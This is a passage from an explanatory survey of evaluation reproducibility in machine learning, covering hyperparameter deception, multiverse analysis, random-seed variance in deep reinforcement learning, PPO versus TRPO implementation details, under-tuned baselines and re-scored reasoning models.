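Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, note that there are no standards for designing LLM judges and that researchers typically choose the prompt, rating scale and model by intuition. Across ten judge models and two tasks, the choice of model caused most of the variation. Their judges were still 96.5% accurate on average at classifying answers as right or wrong, so the choice of judge probably matters less where the correct verdict is clear. It is often less clear whether a partly helpful answer to a dangerous request counts as harmful.

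Choices made after grading can also change results. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) compared two equally defensible rules for merging repeated test runs of eight models. Switching rules changed the results for four models and moved the study's headline figure by seven percentage points.

### Hyperparameter deception

The range of settings to search is another choice of this kind. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, Adam did worse than simpler optimizers when the search left out ε, but matched them when the search included it. Both searches were reasonable, since the first copied a well-known published experiment and the second followed later work that had argued for tuning ε.

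Cooper and colleagues use the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where a way of comparing algorithms could lead to one conclusion and, with another permissible hyperparameter search or random seed, to its negation, even if no one intends to deceive.

They define "could" by imagining a demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants a reader to believe a particular conclusion. The demon may run any permissible search with any seed, delete the records it dislikes, and show the reader the rest. It has an average computing budget of t and cannot control the random number generator. If even this demon cannot lead the reader to opposite conclusions, an honest researcher with the same budget cannot do so by accident.

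Cooper and colleagues write ◇ₜBp for "the demon can reliably make the reader believe p within budget t". A comparison is safe from deception if

not (◇ₜBp and ◇ₜB not-p)

A defended reader accepts p only if the records support p and the demon could not have produced records supporting not-p within the budget. The demon therefore cannot make a defended reader believe p on one occasion and not-p on another. To make the reader believe not-p, the demon would have to produce records supporting it, but the reader accepts p only if the demon cannot produce such records.

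In practice, nobody can check everything that the demon might do, so Cooper and colleagues also give a usable version for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

Here γ limits how much the permissible searches may differ. No permissible search may be more than e^γ times as likely as another to try any given setting.

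The number of trials an honest researcher needs grows only with the square root of the demon's budget, so quadrupling that budget only doubles the trials needed. But the number rises very quickly with γ. Suppose the demon has a budget of 1,000 trials and the groups have ten trials each. If γ is 0.1, which lets the probabilities differ by about 11%, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. If γ is 1, the researcher needs 1,485 groups, or 14,850 trials.

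The theorem does not apply to the dispute over Adam, because no finite γ covers both a search that always leaves ε at its default and one that draws ε from a continuous range. The researcher would first have to rule out one of these searches, and which one to rule out is the point in dispute. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that any defence depends on the search ranges it uses. They claim only that the defence prevents contradictory conclusions, not that it identifies the better algorithm.

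Their own test shows how much still depends on judgement. They moved the range for ε upwards until Adam's accuracy began to fall, and settled on values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². They then ran 200 random trials per optimizer and, instead of requiring every group to agree, repeatedly drew eleven trials and took a majority verdict. In 79% of these draws, the verdict was that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest of the optimizers, does not beat Adam. That is enough to accept the conclusion if the reader requires 75% agreement, but an 80% threshold would leave the question open.

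The range for ε is also debatable. Adam adapts to each weight by dividing each step by a running measure of the gradient's size plus ε. When ε is 10¹⁰, that measure hardly affects the result, and Adam behaves almost exactly like SGD with momentum, one of the simpler optimizers it was supposed to be compared with.

### Running every defensible combination

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, runs every combination, and reports the spread of results instead of a single one. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency*, using a study that Gelman and Loken had criticised, about fertility and political and religious views.

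They listed five decisions, including which days count as fertile, who counts as single and whom to exclude, and took the options from the original team's own publications where they could. This gave 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the contradictory ones. The original analysis had found that the effect of fertility on religiosity depended on whether a woman was in a relationship (p = 0.012 in the first of its two studies). Only seven of the 120 combinations (6%) gave a significant result for that finding, close to the 5% expected when there is no effect.

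Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, adapted multiverse analysis to machine learning, where many settings are continuous and every combination may need its own training run. They trained models at a sample of settings and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then chose new trials that would most reduce the total uncertainty. This procedure maps results across the whole range of settings instead of concentrating on the best-scoring region, as ordinary tuning does.

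They applied it to the dispute over Adam, using 96 combinations of learning rate and ε. SGD with momentum outperformed Adam across a wide range of learning rates, but Adam did better at rates below about 0.001. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance gap, and ε explained almost none.

This seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues, who also wanted conclusions that did not depend on arbitrary choices. The two teams' answers about ε probably differ because they searched different ranges. Bell and colleagues varied ε between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁴, while the defended search included values above 10¹⁰. Bell and colleagues also gave both optimizers the same learning rate in each comparison, whereas Cooper and colleagues compared each optimizer at its own best settings.

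### Who decides what is defensible

Bell and colleagues expected the objection that the search space is itself a choice. They answer that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a point, and that stating the range makes the assumptions visible, so that others can criticise or extend it. Their own paper supports this, since its stated ranges make it possible to explain the disagreement over ε, although assumptions can still be wrong when they are stated.

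Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers have little guidance on which options are interchangeable. They propose sorting decisions by whether the options are equivalent, are not equivalent, or the researcher can't tell. In a safety study, two well-tested graders might be equivalent. A grader that marks polite refusals as compliance is not equivalent to its corrected replacement, and including it would add variation from a known fault. It may be unclear whether an old benchmark and a new one measure the same thing. In such cases, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating the multiverse as exploratory.

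The choice of options can decide the outcome. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran versions of this analysis on the same three data sets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of those decisions, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Rohrer et al. also describe a large political science multiverse in which much of the spread came from analyses that were no longer justified once a critic had specified the research question. A result can therefore look more fragile than it is because the options are poor, or more solid because they are favourable.

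*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact* (2025) proposes collecting the analysis options from a group of researchers, because a single team can still add or omit options selectively. This takes the choice away from the people with the most to gain, but a whole field can share a bad habit, such as leaving ε at its default.

Readers can also misinterpret the spread of results. If 30 of 36 combinations favour a new method, that does not mean it has an 83% chance of being better, because the combinations reuse the same answers and the count depends on how many options the researcher listed for each decision. Rohrer and colleagues therefore value the multiverse mainly as a tool for reflection and criticism, and warn against taking it too seriously for reaching conclusions.

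The method can also require too many training runs. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) calculates that five decisions with four options each give 1,024 combinations, and few safety teams could train that many models. However, many of the choices in the safety example come after training. A team that has saved its models' answers from three checkpoints on two benchmarks can score them with three graders and two rules for garbled text. That gives 36 versions of the gap without any new training, and a reader could see whether the one in the abstract is typical or the largest.

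## Random seeds and implementation details in deep reinforcement learning

A team has to train again to measure how much training itself varies, because saved answers can't show this. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning have repeated training runs on a large scale since 2017.

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called the agent, to act in a game or simulation. The agent's score is its return, the total reward it collects in one attempt. Common tests include Atari video games and simulated robots such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah. The agent learns from data that its own behaviour produces. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) explains that this makes training very sensitive to chance, because a small early difference between two agents changes what each experiences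 next and can therefore keep growing.

### Ten identical runs in two groups

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, studied trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. They trained ten agents with the same tuned settings but different random seeds, split the runs at random into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly on Half-Cheetah (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) but not on Hopper (p = 0.18). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives the same statistics for Half-Cheetah, so both papers apparently describe the same experiment.

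All ten runs used the same recipe, so the significant result is a false positive. A valid test at the 5% level should produce one in about 5% of random splits, but a t-value of 9 is suspiciously large. If the scores were normally distributed, even separating the five best runs from the five worst would typically give a t-value of about 4. The researchers describe their test as an average across all of training, so it probably counted many points on each learning curve as separate evidence, even though neighbouring points in a run are closely related. That would make the p-value too small.

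The experiment still shows that two teams could each average five honest runs of the same algorithm and publish visibly different curves. It also shows that a hundred answers from one trained model provide only one observation of the training method, however much they reveal about that model.

Some researchers chose their random seeds by how well they performed. Islam and colleagues found that several public codebases included a search for the best seed. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven well-known papers, two of which reported only their top few runs. If a team trains five agents and averages the best three, its average will be about 0.55 standard deviations too high.

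Publishing the seed does not solve this problem. Nagarajan and colleagues found that running the same seed again may not even reproduce the result, because many calculations on graphics processors are not deterministic by default. They built a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm for playing Atari games, that gave identical results every time on the same machine but different results on another. Exact repetition helps researchers find out why a result occurred, but it can't show whether an algorithm would do as well with other seeds.

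### One algorithm in several codebases

Henderson and colleagues also compared public implementations of the same algorithms. The table gives the average return over five runs for TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another standard algorithm. Every policy network had two layers of 64 units.

| Algorithm and codebase | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
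| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

A team could compare its new method with a TRPO score of 205 or 1,939 on Half-Cheetah and truthfully report using a public implementation either way. The gap is about six standard errors wide, so random seeds do not explain it. The ranking of the codebases also changed between tasks. The OpenAI version of TRPO was the best of the three on Hopper and the worst on Half-Cheetah. One known difference is that the rllab version predicted future rewards with a linear model, while the others used a neural network.

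Tuning also changed the baseline results. With their best settings, Islam and colleagues got an average return of 3,576 from TRPO on Half-Cheetah after 500 training iterations. The rllab team had reported 1,914 after the same number. Two later papers that reported TRPO or DDPG as a baseline had used a different network size from the one that worked best in these experiments.

### How many runs a comparison needs

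Suppose that a method's score varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and that a team trains each of two methods n times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level finds a significant difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap Δ must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, because a normal draw falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. So Δ must equal 2.80·σ√(2/n), which gives

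n = 2 · (2.80 · σ / Δ)²

If the true gap is one standard deviation, n is 15.7, or about 16 runs per method. The formula assumes σ is known, so a team that has to estimate it from the same runs needs 17. The table includes that correction.

| Runs per method | Chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 5 | 29% | 2.0 standard deviations |
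| 10 | 56% | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 17 | 81% | 1.0 standard deviation |

Papers usually report far fewer runs. In the list that Henderson and colleagues compiled, the most common number was five, and no paper reported more than nine. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that three to ten runs were still the norm four years later. Researchers do so few runs mainly because of the computation required. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of processor time.

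One standard deviation between runs can be a large fraction of a method's score. The DDPG score of 4,198 on Half-Cheetah has a standard error of 606, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 1,355, or 32% of the score. With five runs per method and the same spread for both, another method would need to score about 65% higher to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Henderson and colleagues report that on a walking task, the ACKTR algorithm scored 44% higher than DDPG on average, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%.

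Small samples also exaggerate the gains that researchers do detect. With five runs per method, an observed gap must be at least about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant, assuming the runs estimate the standard deviation correctly. If the true gap is one standard deviation, any significant result overstates it by about 50% or more. A journal that published only significant results would therefore report exaggerated gains, even if no team had tried more than one setting.

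### Interval estimates and the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues measured this uncertainty on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets two to three hours of play to learn each game. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples of those runs to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs might have reported.

Researchers usually summarised this benchmark by averaging each game's scores over the runs and taking the median of the 26 averages. This median varied so much that several published values were far too high or too low. The papers may have put two algorithms, DER and OTR, in the wrong order. Researchers would have needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median well, but the informal advice in the field was to use 20 or 30.

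The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. SPR's average lead over another algorithm was only 0.08. Giving both algorithms the same number of runs doesn't cancel the bias, because its size and direction depend on the algorithm.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend two changes that a team can make with the runs it already has. One is to report an interval, using a stratified bootstrap:

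1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as the team recorded, with replacement.
2. Calculate the summary score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Ten runs per game were enough for these intervals to contain the true value about as often as they should, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

The other change is to replace the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all games and runs. With 26 games and five runs, that is about 65 of the 130 scores. An ordinary mean is vulnerable to outliers. On a larger Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game, which inflated their means. The median can hide failures, since an algorithm could score zero on almost half the games without changing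 it. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and varies much less between sets of runs than the median.

When Agarwal and colleagues applied such methods to other benchmarks, many published improvements looked doubtful. On a set of six robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the researchers estimated the probability that a run of the newer algorithm would outscore one of the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game. This probability was only 50% to 70% for several claimed improvements, and 40% to 50% for one. A low probability does not rule out a gain, because a small but consistent improvement would also produce a value near 50%.

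One of the cases Agarwal and colleagues examined involved both uncertainty and a difference in scoring. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat DER, an older algorithm adapted to short training. But CURL's published results were, in effect, its best scores during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published scores. DER was also better when both algorithms were scored at the end of training. The apparent progress came from choosing checkpoints by their scores, as the team in the invented study did.

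Henderson and colleagues recommend significance tests, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because readers tend to take a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and because even a trivial effect becomes significant with enough data. The power calculation is useful either way, because the number of runs also determines the width of the confidence interval. With five runs per method, the 95% interval for the difference typically extends about 1.5 standard deviations to either side. With 16 runs, it extends about 0.7.

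### Seeds used for tuning

In the cases so far, the settings were fixed before anyone saw results from the seeds. If a researcher instead chooses settings by their scores on a few seeds, that selection will inflate the winning settings' score on those seeds.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured how much performance drops when settings tuned on one set of seeds are tested on new seeds. One experiment tuned PPO, a widely used successor to TRPO, on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. It compared random search with DEHB, an evolutionary method that trains many settings briefly and continues only with the promising ones. Each search had a budget equal to ten full training runs. The table shows the average cost of the chosen settings, where lower is better.

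| Seeds used to score each setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB beat random search on the tuning seeds whenever it used five seeds or fewer, but it did much worse on new seeds in every row. A paper that reported only the tuning scores would have recommended the wrong settings.

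The random search figures look like ordinary selection inflation, which shrinks when each setting's score is averaged over several seeds. The DEHB figures are harder to explain this way. An attempt at Acrobot ends after 500 steps, so a cost of 465 means the agents failed nearly every time. Settings that fail on nine seeds out of ten would succeed on all five tuning seeds only about once in 100,000 tries. Some other difference between tuning and testing probably contributed. The results also varied widely between repeated searches, so the exact ratios mean little.

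The general pattern is still convincing, because it also appeared with another algorithm, on other tasks and with a third tuner. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend choosing settings on one set of seeds, reporting scores on a separate set, and publishing both sets. They warn in particular against reporting the new method's score on its tuning seeds and the baseline's score on fresh ones. This would favour the new method even if both had received the same tuning budget.

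"Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them" shows that a team can tune a baseline with few training runs. On three Procgen games, it compared automated tuners with the published settings for an algorithm called IDAAC. IDAAC's developers had used 810 training runs to find those settings. With 64 runs per search, a tuner called DEHB found settings that ranked slightly better on new seeds.

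### PPO and TRPO with the same details

If one program keeps outperforming another across more runs and fresh seeds, researchers still don't know which part of the better program caused the difference. They have studied this question most closely for proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers later used to train language models on human preferences.

PPO and TRPO both try to improve the policy without changing it too much at once. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the agent expected. TRPO solves

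maximise the average of ρ·A, subject to KL ≤ δ

where KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones. PPO drops this constraint and limits the ratio inside the objective:

maximise the average of min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

The clip function keeps ρ, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. Researchers generally believed that this clipping made PPO better than TRPO.

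Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code. The paper that introduced PPO mentioned them only briefly or not at all, and the TRPO baselines did not have them. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalises the agent's observations, initialises the network in a particular way and lowers the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without such details. Each average return in the table is based on at least 80 agents.

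| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

A conventional comparison would test PPO with the implementation details against TRPO without them, and PPO would win by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Each figure is based on at least 80 agents, so these leads would hold up in a rerun. But when TRPO has the details too, PPO's lead falls to 242 points on Walker2d and to 47 on Hopper, which is well within the margin of error, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid.

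Engstrom and colleagues conclude that implementation details matter more than the choice of algorithm. The table supports this, but not their further remark that the algorithm seems to have no significant effect once the details are the same, because the gaps of 242 and 224 points are too large to be seed noise.

They also trained a version of PPO without clipping but with well-chosen implementation details. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, better on every task than PPO with clipping but without those details. Full PPO, which has both, did clearly better only on Walker2d. Clipping was therefore not necessary for good results, although it is the usual explanation for PPO's success.

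The tuning effort in this re-test was also unequal. For PPO, Engstrom and colleagues took the details from OpenAI's code and searched over only a few other settings. For TRPO with the details, they also searched over the details themselves and added a schedule for δ. That larger search may partly explain TRPO's win on Humanoid. But OpenAI's developers had already tuned the PPO code, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much tuning they did.

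### Is a detail part of the method?

These results could mean that PPO really is better than TRPO, if the implementation details are considered part of PPO, or the details could be confounders, meaning differences between the two programs that are unrelated to the idea being tested.

There is a good case for including the details, because anyone who downloads PPO gets them and they affect how the algorithm works as well as how well it scores. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far each update moved the policy on Humanoid. The distance kept rising during training without the details, but with them it peaked halfway through and then fell. Clipping did not keep the ratio ρ within its intended limits in either version. A description of PPO that mentions only clipping therefore leaves out much of what controls its behaviour.

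The case for calling them confounders is that most of the details can go into almost any algorithm of this kind. If they improve TRPO as much as PPO, they say nothing about clipping. This can be tested by comparing how much each algorithm gains from the details:

(PPO with − PPO without) − (TRPO with − TRPO without)

If the implementation details help PPO and TRPO about equally, they are confounders. If they help PPO much more, that is a reason to treat them as part of PPO. On Hopper, PPO gained 52 points less than TRPO, with a margin of error of about 220, so the details look like confounders. On Walker2d, PPO gained 298 points more than TRPO (557 against 259), which suggests that some details suit PPO better. On Humanoid, PPO gained 132 points and TRPO gained 444, so the details helped TRPO, the baseline, far more than PPO, the method they came with.

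The answer therefore depends on the task and on what a paper claims. If the claim is that a particular program trains better agents, the details can count as part of the method. If the claim is that clipping is better than TRPO's constraint, both must be tested with the same details. The PPO results supported the first claim much better than the second, although clipping received the credit.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested many more details. They built one program with over 50 adjustable choices and trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. Setting all the choices at random produced very poor agents, so they varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the rest at settings that worked. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a team could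 expect after trying about 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

Some rarely reported choices had large effects. Starting the last layer of the policy network with smaller weights improved the score on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the values the agent learns to predict was crucial on two tasks but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The value clipping in the original PPO code made results worse at every threshold. Copying all of a method's details into a baseline therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because some may be useless or harmful there, and the baseline may need others.

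Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared six objectives within the same program. PPO's performed best on four of the five tasks and close to the best on the fifth. This is better evidence for PPO's central idea than a comparison between separate codebases, but it does not contradict the finding about TRPO, which was not among the six. The shared settings were also close to the PPO defaults, so the other objectives were tested with details that earlier developers had chosen for PPO. They say they did not mean to show that one objective is better in general, because some of the others were designed for different conditions.

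The same test applies to the new prompt format in the invented safety study. If the format improves the baseline as much as it improves the new training method, the improvement is not evidence for the method.

### From the equations to the benchmark

Two teams that agree on the algorithm may still give their agents different tasks. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that papers define algorithms for an abstract mathematical problem, with states, actions, rewards and rules for moving between states. Researchers use software to turn an Atari game into such a problem, and they often don't report the choices they made in doing so.

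In many Atari games, the player has several lives. The software can end an attempt when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. Two popular libraries, CleanRL and StableBaselines3, end it after one lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium end it when the game is over. In Castro's experiments with a standard algorithm, this option had a large effect on the scores. The number of screen images the agent sees at once and the number of frames for which it repeats each action also had large effects. Two teams could use the same algorithm, hyperparameters and game, leave everything else at its default, and still get scores that are not comparable.

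Castro also describes a case where tuning reversed a published result. The paper introducing SimPLe reported that it beat Rainbow, an older algorithm, on Atari 100k. Another team then tuned Rainbow for the benchmark and found that it performed much better. That tuned version is DER, which later did better than CURL.

Castro recommends stating exactly how the software implements the abstract problem, tuning on some games and testing on others, and relying less on scores that combine many games. Castro makes the last recommendation despite having co-authored the paper that proposed the interquartile mean, which is one such score. Castro's objection in 2025 was that the ranking of two algorithms could change dramatically with the choice of games. An interval based on random seeds leaves out that uncertainty because it treats the list of games as fixed. Results for each game would show where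 a method helps, but each rests on fewer runs and is noisier than the combined score.

### The same problem in a large language model

Seed noise of this size also occurs in supervised training, where a model learns from worked examples rather than its own behaviour. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised training to fine-tune a language model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. For several weeks, they attributed small drops in accuracy to faults in their training data and built five new datasets to fix them. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, which they say they should have done at the start.

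| Seed | Average accuracy | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% |

The scores spanned 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change in data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. The test questions were the same each time and the model did not sample its answers at random, so the spread came from training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. One idea had been to train only on the examples with the best-structured reasoning, but a model trained on those scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

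The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. If that estimate is right, two single runs of the same recipe would differ by about five points on average. Using the power formula with a stricter target of 90%, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either number of runs.

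Three runs of one model with one recipe are too few to measure the noise precisely: the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the three scores are almost the same, so most runs may score similarly while an occasional one goes badly wrong. In the low-scoring run, the model often failed to answer in the requested format, which probably explains part of the drop.

One effect on accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance, even though it was smaller than the 7.7-point spread between seeds. Recipes with a further stage of training on examples without reasoning scored 6.9 points lower than recipes without it. This estimate came from 15 separately trained models, and randomly reassigning them to the two groups would produce a difference this large less than 0.1% of the time. An effect smaller than the spread between seeds can therefore be real, but detecting it takes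 many training runs.

Other measurements barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that the language measure was at its maximum, so it had little room to vary. A refusal rate close to 100% has the same limitation. To find out how noisy its safety score is, a team has to repeat the training and measure that score, because noise in another measure, even on the same models, may be much larger or smaller.

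## Baselines that received less care: reinforcement learning for language models

A baseline is under-tuned if researchers ran it at worse settings than they would have found with the effort they spent on their new method. An under-tuned baseline inflates the new method's gain even if the new method's own score is exactly right. Let N be the new method's score, B the baseline's reported score, and B* the score the baseline would reach with equal care. Then

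N − B = (N − B*) + (B* − B)

The first bracket is the gain from the method, and the second is what the baseline lost from too little tuning. More seeds, more questions or a held-out test will reduce the noise in N and B but won't shrink the second bracket. If a better learning rate would lift the baseline in the invented study from 74% to 80%, six of the eight points come from the baseline's missing tuning.

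### SimPLe and Rainbow

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict a game's next screen image and uses those predictions to practise playing. It needs only 100,000 interactions with the real game. The paper reported that Rainbow needed at least twice as many to reach the same score on more than half of the games.

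Few researchers had tested Rainbow with limited play, so SimPLe's developers tuned it themselves. However, they tuned it for runs of one million interactions, ten times as long as SimPLe's.

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) adapted Rainbow to the short runs by changing three settings. Their version learned after every interaction instead of every fourth, looked 20 steps ahead instead of 3 when estimating future rewards, and started learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000. Rainbow's developers had chosen the original delay for runs of 50 million interactions, where it hardly matters, but it takes up a fifth of a run of 100,000. The adapted Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000 its median score was about 25% higher, and it was ahead in 17 of 26 games. Van Hasselt and his co-authors expected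 more tuning to improve it further.

SimPLe had also improved in the meantime. In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues point out that the tuned Rainbow's 17 wins were against their first preprint, and they now count 13 wins for each side. Kielak reports the same even split for a second adapted Rainbow, which used a small fraction of the computation, in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020). Castro describes the tuned Rainbow as significantly stronger than SimPLe, but the two tied in the later count.

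### Tuning a model that needs no training

Similar comparisons are now common for language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes an answer more likely if it scores higher than the model's average answer to the same question.

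The baseline is often the same model before reinforcement learning. It needs tuning even though nobody trains it, because its score depends on the prompt, the maximum answer length, how the scoring program extracts the final result, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. During reinforcement learning, the model makes thousands of attempts and earns rewards only for answers that the program can read, so it adapts to the answer format. The baseline has had no such practice, so a badly chosen prompt or format can hurt it much more than the trained model.

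Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much such choices matter. They tested nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. One of their tests, AIME'24, has 30 questions from a mathematics competition, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

They put the standard deviation between seeds at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the distance between the best and worst seeds, because a score based on 30 independently sampled answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME'24 is mostly between 2 and 8 points, which is still large compared with the gains researchers report.

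Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely words from the choice, moved them by up to 8. The same model's scores on AIME'24 also differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware. About half of that could be luck, since five averages of ten runs each would typically span around four points. Switching between two common testing programs usually changed scores by one or two points, but one model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

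### Re-scoring the trained models

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-scored published models in a single setup, using the best sampling settings for each model and ten runs on the small tests. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separately re-scored some of the same models, averaging 32 runs. The table shows three models made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek.

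| Model | AIME'24, as first reported | AIME'24, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME'24, Tu and colleagues | AIME'25, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, untreated | – | 28.7% | – | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 30.3% |

Open-RS3's reported score is 17 points above the first re-scored average, or 3.7 times the standard deviation between single runs. A lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the original test conditions were probably different. In the shared setup, Open-RS3 beat the untreated model by only one point.

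Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning on this model brought no meaningful gain, and show that the improvements on AIME'24 fall within the range of the original model's runs. This test is strict because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's six-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to luck in sampling the answers, but the paper counts STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement.

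The lead shrank to 1.7 points on AIME'25, the next year's questions. The change was larger for LIMR, which was trained from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR led that model by ten points on AIME'24 but trailed it by one on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to the older test. Choosing settings or a checkpoint by AIME'24 scores would produce it, but so could chance, if the training happened to help with the topics of one year's 30 questions.

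Several gains held up. DeepScaleR led the untreated model by about eight points in both years. Reinforcement learning also clearly improved base models. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. However, Qwen's own post-trained version of that model scores 82.9%, so Oat-Zero is an improvement only over the base model. Another model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat Qwen's post-trained version of the same base model on five of six tests.

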